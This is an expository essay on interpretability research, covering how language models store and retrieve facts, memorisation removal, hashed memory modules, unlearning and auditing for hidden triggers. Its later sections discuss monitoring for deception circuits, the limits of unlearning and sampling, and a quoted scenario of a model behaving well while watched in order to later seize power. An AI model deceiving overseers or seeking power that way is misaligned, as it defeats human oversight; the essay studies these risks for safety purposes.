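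In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more definite answer. ARC had previously imagined accepting some facts about computation without explanation, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns". It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. Given a chess program and its opponent, the explanation should predict how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a number of games would. The explanation may take only facts about the data as given, such as which word follows "Barack". For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. Answering a very specific question that takes n bits to state may require another n bits of advice.

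This plan uses a preference for simple assumptions instead of a strict line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of parameters can represent it. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, since stating it requires specifying the model, so it would not be sensible to assume it as a basic fact about the world. If someone pairs inputs with outputs at random, there is nothing simpler than the pairs themselves, so the explanation includes them.

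The reply is good, but conditional description length shows that it depends on the explainer not already having the model's weights. Anyone who has them can state "this model always behaves nicely" in a few words. The statement is long only for an explainer who has to describe the world before receiving the model, so ARC's method would have to keep that order.

Even if the reply is right, most of the counting argument still holds for stored facts. The sports of 1,500 athletes are facts about the data, so ARC would take them as given instead of explaining them, but its algorithm would still need to contain a copy of them. The researcher describes this part of the plan as testable but not ARC's current focus. The progress so far is in networks that contain no facts. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with random weights better than sampling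 does, and the advantage is largest for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the right answer for events 100 times rarer than one in N.

ARC's work also shows that knowing everything about a system can leave its behaviour unexplained. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a correlation between distant cells might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation would then be longer than the system it explains, which ARC once hoped would not happen. ARC's response is that if gliders appear by chance often enough to matter, searching for them should take no more computation than running the game.

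### Information that an observer can't use

Kolmogorov's definition ignores how much computation a description requires, which produces an odd result when y is the network itself. Anyone who has the weights and a list of the names can write out the athlete table with one instruction, "run the network on each name", so the table's conditional description length is close to zero. The same instruction works for every other fact the network stores, as long as the person knows what to ask. By this measure the weights already explain the contents, yet nobody can read the contents from them. Similarly, an encrypted almanac is useless in practice without the key, but its K(x|y) is hardly greater than a readable almanac's, because a program could in principle try every possible key until it produced a list of sports.

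Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that reflects this difference. They represent an observer by a family V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average number of bits that any method in V needs to state Y without help, and H_V(Y|X) the smallest average when the method can also see X. The usable information is

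I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Given unlimited computation, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but it contains almost no usable information for a method that only processes ordinary language. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information, although in Shannon's theory no processing can add information. Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, because some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse.

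The idea of usable information describes fact lookup well. An athlete's full name determines the sport, so in Shannon's terms the information is present before the first layer and later layers can't add to it. Google DeepMind trained linear classifiers at different depths of Pythia, and they predicted the sport better from later layers than from the summed name vectors. For an observer limited to linear classifiers, the MLP layers therefore create usable information about the sport. The measure doesn't explain how the layers do this, but it defines precisely what it means for the answer to become readable.

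*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can also be negative for a single case. If an observer would give baseball a probability of 1/3 without seeing an athlete's name and 1/4 after seeing it, and the athlete does play baseball, the name provided about −0.4 bits of usable information. Similarly, a world model that is good on average will make some entries harder to guess than if the explainer had known nothing.

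Finzi and colleagues go further and divide what an observer sees into structure and noise. They minimise the same two-part sum as Grünwald and Vitányi, but allow only programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The length of the program that minimises the sum is the "epiplexity" of the data (short for epistemic complexity), and the expected number of bits for the data given that program is its time-bounded entropy. Changing T can move information from one part to the other.

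The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from real randomness. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The shortest description of the output is the seed plus a short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to a reasonable amount of computation, the output has nearly the maximum entropy, about a million bits, and almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Such generators are in everyday use. The one in JAX, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

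If somebody used such a generator to assign sports to a million athletes, an explainer who knew the seed could describe the assignments in one line, while one who didn't would need 1.585 million bits to list them. General knowledge wouldn't reduce that number. Failing to find a pattern in a table therefore doesn't show that the table has none.

In the Game of Life, limited computation creates something to learn. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, but one with less time does better by learning how gliders and other objects move. Knowing how the data were generated can remove the need for this learning. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a good deal, but that there may be far less left to learn if the model also receives the simulator's code. Whether this happens depends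 on how much computation the model can use to run that code.

Finzi and colleagues' examples of data with high entropy and little structure include files of API keys, which are randomly generated passwords for software. A patternless table of athletes is similar. Their measure gives some support to the view that such entries are not worth studying, since nothing in them helps with other data. But it deliberately ignores whether the information matters for a particular purpose, and an API key can matter a great deal to its owner.

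### Patterns that people can't see

In the athlete examples, the explainer knows more than the network's table would suggest, but an explainer can also know less than the network has learned. Programmers know that base64 codes such as "VA==" follow from the binary form of each letter, but to someone who has never heard of base64, a list of letters and their codes looks like a lookup table with no rule. A network that had learned the rule would need no table, yet this person would describe what it does by listing entries, and might conclude that the network had memorised them.

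Testing a network on codes that were not in its training data can reveal this mistake, even if nobody knows the rule. If the network produces those codes correctly, it must be using some regularity. The test is less useful for facts about a limited set of things, such as countries and their capitals, because a large language model has probably seen all of them.

People can learn the rule behind Base64 in a few minutes, but scientific data may not have a rule they can learn so easily. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has greatly improved the prediction of DNA and protein sequences, although the patterns it finds are often difficult for people to understand and give them no biological insight. The network can partly compress these sequences, but to a biologist its predictions may be little better than a long list of unexplained results. Amodei thinks interpretability research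 can help people understand such patterns, and mentions recent papers that point in this direction.

In these cases the explainer's world model has to improve before the explanation can get shorter. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed doing this by searching for a body of written knowledge, z, that people could use to make the predictions themselves. A good z seems plausible to people to begin with and lets them predict the data well. This means minimising the number of bits needed to describe z under a human prior plus the number needed to describe the data to a person who has z. For protein data, z might contain regularities that biologists hadn't noticed, but for the athletes it could contain little apart from the almanac.

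Christiano's scheme is meant for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* warns that if the people overseeing a model lack its knowledge, the model may easily deceive them with plans that look good but have serious negative consequences. Training the model to answer questions isn't enough, because people can only train it on questions they can answer. Rewarding it for predictions that come with convincing explanations wouldn't ensure that the explanations had anything to do with the predictions. Christiano's scheme does ensure this, because people make the predictions from the explanation, z.

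It isn't clear that people could judge a z long enough to hold what a large network has learned. They couldn't assess it one piece at a time, because the plausibility of one part may depend on many others. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is that people with AI assistance would only need to judge whether a change made z more or less plausible, which is easier than assigning a probability to the whole.

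## Whether mechanism and contents separate in trained networks

Researchers can explain how a network retrieves facts without listing them only if the network keeps the retrieval mechanism separate from the facts. An ordinary program can store athletes and their sports in one file and the code that searches it in another, so deleting the first file leaves the code intact. Training doesn't necessarily produce this separation. In GPT-2, some of the attention heads that extract facts also store pairings of subject and attribute in their own parameters.

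Separation could mean that the entries have their own weights, which someone could delete without breaking the rest of the network. It could also mean only that the network retrieves every entry by the same steps, so a description of those steps stays true whichever entries are stored. An associative memory is separable only in the second sense, because it uses the same steps for every entry but stores them all in one matrix. That is sufficient for the view that understanding retrieval is enough, which doesn't require separate weights. Many experiments still test for separate weights, because removing some and measuring what the network can still do is fairly easy.

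### Removing weights that few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights that a language model uses to recite its training text. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when one changes the weights slightly in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. Each memorised passage is very sensitive to some directions, but those directions differ from passage to passage. If a direction has a curvature of 50 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. Low average curvature should therefore mark the directions that serve only a few examples.

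To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they found the main patterns vⱼ in its inputs and the main patterns uᵢ in the error signals at its output. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum over pairs of patterns:

W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of a pair is the strength of its output pattern times the strength of its input pattern. Merullo and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 per cent of the total, and set every other Cᵢⱼ to zero. They did this in two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public.

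The researchers chose training passages that the model had memorised. Given a prompt of 64 tokens, the model produced an exact copy of the next 48 tokens 99.9 per cent of the time before the edit and 3.4 per cent of the time after it. On historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the method, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that learns from examples of text to forget did nearly as well on the training passages, but the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

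Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit hurt the model's performance more when it had to recall a fact than when it could read the fact in the prompt, as one would expect if the edit removed contents and left the mechanism. But the edit also impaired arithmetic, which should have survived if only stored entries were removed, because addition follows a rule. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned in the same words as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions stayed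 at about 26. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

The effect also varied by type of fact. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives dropped by 78 per cent. The averaging step could explain this, because the method sorts weights by how widely the model uses them. A frequently used fact helps with many examples and so looks like shared structure, while a rarely needed rule looks like a memorised entry. The method therefore only partly separates mechanism from contents.

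Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit completely deleted any memorised text. When they perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect further training to bring memorised text back. The edit may have only blocked access to text that the model still stores. More generally, removing weights shows that a task depends on them, but not what they do.

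In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and added 500 images of random noise with random labels. The noise images amount to a lookup table, because learning the label of one doesn't help predict the label of another. When the researchers kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the network still had nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30 per cent on the noise. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the two, because accuracy on both rose together as the researchers kept more.

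In another experiment they gave a tenth of the photographs wrong labels. In a layer near the end of the network, the separation was clear when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, and weaker when they used the whole training set. So a researcher may need to know already which examples the network has memorised to get a clean separation. Bernstein and colleagues also stress that their method can't make a network forget a chosen example. It weakens memorised material in bulk, so it can't be used to find the weights for George Brett.

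### Starting and stopping recitation

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that start a recitation and check whether they do the same job for other kinds of text. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model's output departed from the memorised text, to find the exact token where recitation begins or fails. For example, the memorised text has a full stop after "is a Polish weightlifter", but the model predicts "who".

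They then searched for small circuits, or sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They tested each circuit by replacing the signals on its connections with signals from a paired prompt. A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43 per cent of the total, accounted for most of the choice of whether to start a recitation. For continuing a recitation, 14 connections were enough. Randomly chosen connections had almost no effect.

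Although the researchers found the circuits using Wikipedia text, they could use them to block recitation in other kinds of text. Using the 14-connection circuit reduced how often the model chose the memorised token from 77.6 to 10.2 per cent on computer code, from 86.4 to 20.5 per cent on emails and from 90.5 to 4.5 per cent on general web pages. Starting a recitation was much harder. Transferring signals in the opposite direction raised the rate to at most about 24 per cent on any of these.

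One hypothesis, from Lasy and colleagues, is that a shared mechanism triggers recitation while the text itself is stored elsewhere. They propose it partly because an earlier study of the same model found memorised passages hard to disrupt. A small trigger could be easy to break even if the stored text is spread through the whole network. The retrieval view needs this kind of separation between mechanism and contents.

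But the evidence for it is thin. Lasy and colleagues point out that blocking might work just by making other tokens more likely. The paired prompts for the 14-connection circuit also differ only in their last token, so the circuit may do little more than carry the identity of that token. When the researchers set the signals to zero or to an average, instead of taking them from a paired prompt, the circuits no longer explained the model's behaviour, which suggests that they partly reflect the choice of pairs.

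### Memory that is separate by design

One can also build a network with a separate store instead of looking for one in a trained network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a memory module developed at DeepSeek, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers rebuilding information that a lookup table could supply. When one model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" represented a country in layers 1 and 2 and a royal title in layer 4, and did not represent Diana until layer 6.

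Engram adds tables of learned vectors, and the text alone determines which rows the model reads. Suppose the text so far ends with "forward Tim Duncan" and each word is one token. Engram first merges variants of the same token, such as "Tim" and "tim", which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. It then takes the last two tokens and the last three, here "tim duncan" and "forward tim duncan". A hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic, converts each sequence into a row number.

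A much simpler hash than Engram's shows how this works. It multiplies the first token's number by 7, adds the second token's number, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows in the table. If "tim" is token 5 and "duncan" is token 8, the sum is 43. In a table with 11 rows the remainder is 10, so the model reads row 10. Token 1 followed by token 3 also gives 10, so the two phrases share a row even though they are unrelated. In a table with 13 rows the remainders are 4 and 10, so the phrases have separate rows. Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own hash function and a prime number of rows, and joins all the vectors it reads into one vector, e.

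This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the model needs a way to ignore it when it doesn't suit the context. It computes a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h·k/√d)

Here h is the current residual stream vector, k is a learned transformation of e, and d is their dimension. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model then multiplies another transformation of e by α, applies a small smoothing step, and adds the result to the residual stream.

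Such tables are now part of released models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters of Engram memory, or about 768 million rows of 256 numbers each. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar hashed memory in another family of models.

Other designs make different parts of the lookup visible. Product-key memory (2019) selects rows by comparing the network's internal state with learned keys, so nobody can tell from the text alone which rows it will use. Systems such as RETRO look up passages of ordinary text, which anyone can read. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory explicit if it has its own interface for storing or retrieving information. The survey counts Engram as explicit and leaves out ordinary MLP weights, even though they also encode knowledge.

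Cheng and colleagues tested what the memory contributes by switching it off in a trained model with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion were in the memory's tables. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on factual questions, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of factual knowledge.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers warn that the rest of the network had never trained without its memory, so switching the memory off may disrupt the network as well as remove information. A comparison with a model of the same size but no Engram tables also fits their interpretation poorly. The memory raised the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, only from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent, and on PopQA, another test of factual knowledge, from 19.2 to 19.4. The score on a collection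 of difficult reasoning tasks rose by 5 points. If the tables mainly stored facts, one would expect scores on factual questions to rise the most.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the memory freeing early layers for other work. The vectors in layer 5 of the model with Engram were most like those in about layer 12 of the model without it. In the examples they show, the gate opened widest at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The tables may therefore mostly identify Tim Duncan, and later layers may still supply his sport. Switching off the memory can't show whether the tables also contain the sport, because the model would fail to answer either way.

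### What a known address is worth

Engram's address rule is known exactly, so anyone can work out which rows a text will use before running the model. DeepSeek uses this to fetch rows from cheaper memory in advance. A table with 100 billion parameters, kept outside the graphics processor, slowed the model by at most 2.8 per cent.

Under the rule, altering one row can change the model's behavior only on texts containing a sequence of tokens that leads to that row. Edits to an ordinary MLP layer have no such limit, because its keys overlap.

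The rule does not help anyone interpret a row. The row for "tim duncan" is a list of learned numbers whose effect depends on the gate and the later layers. Even someone with a complete list of names and row numbers would have to query the model or study the later layers to find an athlete's sport, as with any other network.

A row also doesn't correspond to a single fact, because the address depends on the name and not on the question, so the same rows have to serve for Duncan's sport, height and birthplace. Different phrases share rows too. The reduced vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows 9.7 billion pairs, so a table with 16 million rows has about 600 possible pairs for each row, although most of them never occur in real text. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that the stored value becomes ambiguous when unrelated phrases share a row. With eight tables, two given phrases will almost never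 share all their rows, and *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that some sharing may even help by grouping similar phrases.

People can nevertheless change facts through rows they can't read. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, altered only the stored vectors and left the rest of the network as it was. To give an imaginary person called Alex a new employer, they first find a change in the memory's contribution at "Alex" that makes the model give the new answer. They then spread this change over the rows involved, so that for each way of phrasing the question

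sum of the changes to the rows it uses ≈ change needed for the new answer

The method penalises large changes more heavily in rows that many texts are likely to use. Different phrasings of a question can use different rows. For example, a question containing "of Alex" uses a row that one containing "where Alex works" doesn't. The researchers therefore have the model write several versions of each question before they edit any rows.

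On a standard set of invented changes to facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.5 per cent of the time, and 97.0 per cent when the question was reworded. Its score on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent. Simply training the rows at the subject's name worked almost as well on the original wording (99.0 per cent) but reached only 59.1 per cent on new wordings. These results are good evidence for uniform steps, because the same frozen network retrieves whatever the researchers put into the rows. As with ROME, though, changing an answer by editing one place doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

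A network can also make almost no use of a separate memory. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, that had hashed tables much like Engram's. After training, the average gate was at most 0.0141, and the memory never changed the residual stream by more than 0.85 per cent of its size. Removing the tables did almost no harm and cut Logos from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes. A likely reason is that the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens before the memory was added. The next version will have a larger table meant for rare facts, so the problem may be specific to this design. Still, it would have been wrong to assume that either model's facts were in the tables because the tables were built to hold them.

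### Correct answers without an entry

All of these experiments count correct answers, but a model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues (2024) gave the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Their method, PrISM, sorts a model's answers into exact recall, rules of thumb, guesswork and ordinary text prediction.

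They then ran Meng and colleagues' corrupt-and-restore test on each kind of answer. For exact recall, the test again pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. For guesses and rules of thumb, late MLP layers at the last token mattered more. If a study mixes these cases, what it reports as retrieval may therefore be an average of several mechanisms.

This affects how to interpret attempts to remove memorised material. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, the model kept 74 to 86 per cent of its score on questions answered from memory. Some of those answers probably came from facts stored in the 29 layers that the edit did not change, but others may have come from clues in the question, as when Pythia used athletes' names as hints about their sports. Answers inferred from clues use no stored entry, so dividing a network into a lookup mechanism and its contents does not account for them.

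### Facts that only some questions can reach

Any program that can find an entry in a computer's lookup table can use it, but language models often can't do the same with facts they have recently learned. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on a smaller set of data made up of facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. For example, a model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

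The models recalled 97 to nearly 100 per cent of the single facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that chained two together. They answered 77 to 98 per cent of the questions that asked them to name something two facts had in common. In those questions the answer is usually one the model has already learned to give.

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues copied the vector for the subject of the question from one layer into another and let the model continue. The vector came from the same model reading the same question, so copying it added no outside information. Accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The smallest Qwen model went from 7.8 to 44.0 per cent on the biomedical facts. These figures are an upper limit because they come from the layers that worked best, but the researchers report that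 the gains were well above those from generic disturbances of the same kind.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers where the model can use them to answer direct questions, but where the steps that combine facts can't use them. Once the model answers the direct question correctly, the error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact into more useful layers. In one example they followed through training, the range of layers from which copying worked grew for a while, then stopped growing before the model could answer without the copying.

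The result partly supports separation. Moving a vector could not have helped if the facts were missing or the models couldn't combine facts at all, so the contents and the mechanism for using them must both have been present. But the result counts against treating the contents as a plain list. The models would seem to know nearly every fact if tested only on direct questions, but very few if tested only on chained ones. Where a fact is stored affects which questions the model can use it to answer, so a list of facts would also have to record how the model can use each one.

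Dai and colleagues also turned their explanation into a training method. During fine-tuning, the method pushes the subject's vector in a middle layer to resemble the one in a later layer where the fact is available. Accuracy on chained questions improved in all four models they tried and nearly doubled in Qwen2.5, with no loss of direct recall. The method uses one fixed pair of layers for each model and doesn't require knowing where any particular fact is stored.

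## Which safety goals need the entries

*Sparsify*, the research agenda that prompted the estimate of a 10-terabyte manual, gives two examples of how much of a model an explanation might have to cover. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001 per cent of it, enough to recognise the circuits involved in deception and detect when they are active. Interpretability methods that survive further training might require explaining 99.99 per cent or more.

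In a 10-terabyte model, 0.0001 per cent is 10 megabytes, or about ten copies of *Moby-Dick*. Explaining 99.99 per cent would leave a gigabyte unexplained, enough to hold more than three million tables the size of the one for the athletes' sports. Both percentages are guesses, and the smaller one leaves out the work of finding the right 10 megabytes. Anyone who has found a deception circuit can monitor it without understanding the parts of the model around it, but to be sure that the model has no other such circuit, they need to know something about the remaining 99.9999 per cent.

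The kind of claim a developer wants to make therefore matters more than the percentage. Some claims are about every retrieval, such as whether the model's answers come from memory or the prompt. Others are about a specific entry that the developer wants to correct or remove. The most demanding claims are that a network contains no entry of a certain kind, such as dangerous knowledge or a hidden trigger.

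### Claims about every retrieval

Suppose a user pastes in an article that wrongly says Tim Duncan played baseball, then asks a model what sport he played. The model can copy "baseball" from the article or recall "basketball" from its parameters. Research on factual recall suggests how a monitor could tell the two apart. Recall depends on early layers adding attributes to the vector at Duncan's name, while copying depends on attention to the word "baseball". The same monitor could work for any name without a list of the facts the model has stored.

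A tester can also check where the answer came from without looking inside the network, by changing the article's sport to American football and asking again. If the answer changes too, it came from the article. Neither method shows whether a remembered answer is true, because that depends on the entry.

Goals like this one suit the approach Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where they can measure progress with today's models. The tester can easily measure whether a monitor labels answers correctly, having written the articles and knowing which facts are false.

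A monitor might also detect when a network handles an input as a special case. In a discussion of Anthropic's toy models of memorisation, one participant described networks that combine "normal mechanisms" with "hard coded special cases which rarely activate". When the researchers extended the work to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they could arguably detect which training images the network had memorised rather than recognised in its usual way. This is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that the network produced in an unusual way. The participant thought the special cases would have been very hard to separate without understanding superposition, but separating them didn't require a list of them in advance.

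Such a monitor is reliable only if it covers the routes the network uses. Hochman and colleagues found a second working sequence of layers for about four in five facts. If models ever use these alternatives in normal operation, a monitor built around the main sequence could miss some retrievals.

### Claims about one named entry

To correct a fact, a developer needs only the entry for that fact and a sample of other entries to check for side effects. Verifying that a fact is gone is harder than verifying a correction, which succeeds if the model gives the new answer to the questions people ask. A removal fails if any question, or a little further training, brings back the old answer.

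Unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The paper also proposes an unlearning method called RMU, which trains a model so that, in one of the model's layers, hazardous text produces vectors resembling a fixed random vector, while the vectors for ordinary text change little.

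RMU reduced the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. Random guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Assuming the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 52 per cent of the answers before and 8 per cent afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. The researchers needed examples of hazardous text, but they never had to write out what the model knew.

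A low score could mean that the entries are gone, or that the model can no longer reach them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguished the two by choosing facts that don't help to predict one another, making a model unlearn them, retraining it on some and testing it on the others. With the athletes, this would mean unlearning all 1,500 sports, teaching the model 1,000 of them again and asking about the remaining 500. If those 500 entries were gone, the model could only guess. In the experiments, retraining recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

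The lack of a pattern is useful here because a model can't infer the missing facts from the ones it relearns. Merullo and colleagues suspected that their edit had only blocked access to memorised text, and the result is consistent with that.

Developers can avoid the problem by never letting the model learn the facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering protects much less if a user can supply it.

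Filtering training data requires no explanation of the network, because it relies on what went into training. But "dangerous biology" has no agreed list of members, and a developer who wants to remove all of it is claiming that no such entry remains. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, hopes that looking inside models will make it possible "to characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". A test with 3,668 questions can't do this, since it covers only what its writers thought to ask.

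### Going through every feature

*Enumerative safety* is the proposal to list all of a model's features and inspect them for any related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, takes this definition from Nanda. Inspecting every feature is the most direct way to show that a model has none of the dangerous ones.

A complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about all of them, which would cover dangers nobody had thought of, whereas a tester can only try the prompts that come to mind. Supporters hope to show, for example, that no feature for deception takes part in the circuits that produce the model's answers to users. They still expect the list to include unpleasant features, since a model has to represent deception to follow the plot of a crime novel.

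Nobody has a list like this for a large model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more. If so, the list is at most about 3 per cent complete. A person reading one description a minute would need more than 8,000 working years to read a billion. Anthropic already uses AI systems to write the descriptions. One interpretability researcher imagines that large numbers of AI researchers could one day inspect every feature, but would probably give them other safety work first.

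Superposition makes it hard to know when the list is complete. Features are combinations of neurons, so according to the essay, one would have to go through every set of neurons, or even every direction. Just 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by searching for a dictionary of limited size, which may leave features out.

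The essay's main objection would apply even to a complete list. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises weapons in order to warn people. Knowing how dangerous each atom is doesn't help much in predicting whether a molecule is poisonous. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably depends on ordinary features that represent things like the date and the place, and a model without those would be less useful. A model could also follow dangerous instructions from a book it consults, and those instructions would not be in the network.

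This objection is less convincing for stored entries than for features, because an entry that pairs a particular phrase with a harmful action has a fairly obvious use, while a gun feature has many. Yet some dangers may not involve an entry either. The essay quotes Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model doesn't need to have planned its deception, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need to have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model might behave well only because it reasons that this is a good way to gain influence while someone is watching. It could then work out how to seize power when it had the chance, with no stored plan for an inspector to find beforehand.

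In September 2023, the essayist debated these points with an interpretability researcher who thought most published work in the field was very bad but good work was feasible. The researcher compared studying neurons to examining a laptop's transistors one at a time and asking whether each belongs to the web browser, and thought it would be better to recover the program first and then look for its parts.

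The researcher expects this program to be much shorter than the weights because networks generalise. A polynomial with as many parameters as GPT-3 (175 billion) could fit the same training data, but it would do very badly on new data because it would in effect be a lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new text, which suggests that it has learned something simpler than a list.

The critic replied that strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and that a chess network may do the same, in which case there would be no short description of what it has memorised. The researcher agreed that parts of a network would be like this, but thought they were the easy parts, because one could treat them as a database and concentrate on what determines when the rest of the network consults it.

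Setting aside the database of stored facts may be a good way to understand how a network talks, but it is a poor way to show that a network is safe. The argument from generalisation applies only to behaviour that generalises. A hidden trigger could be a single entry that affects one input in a billion, and anyone who ignored the database would miss it. The researcher, however, hoped to learn what a goal looks like inside a network, and eventually how to give a network good goals, and was not defending enumerative safety. Nor did the researcher expect to find a part of the network responsible for lying, since a model could use the same social skills to lie or to be honest.

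The two did not reach agreement. The critic has since become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still sees big problems with them.

### What a clean sample rules out

When checking every entry would cost too much, a developer can check a random sample. Suppose a network stores 10 million entries, and none of the 3,000 that the developer checks is bad. If a share p of all the entries were bad, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent:

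(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the entries are bad, but this means that about 10,000 of the 10 million entries could still be bad.

Checking more entries lowers the limit in proportion. A clean sample of 300,000 could still leave up to about 100 bad entries undetected. If only one entry is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. The developer would have to check 9.5 million entries to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

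For many purposes, the limit that sampling puts on the error rate is good enough. If the bad entries are wrong birthplaces, the harm grows with their number, and a developer may well accept one error in a thousand. But sampling can't rule out the existence of a single entry that would do serious harm by itself.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can choose entries at random. That requires a list of the keys, which a network doesn't come with. The developer could sample names from Wikidata, but a secret trigger phrase would not be among them.

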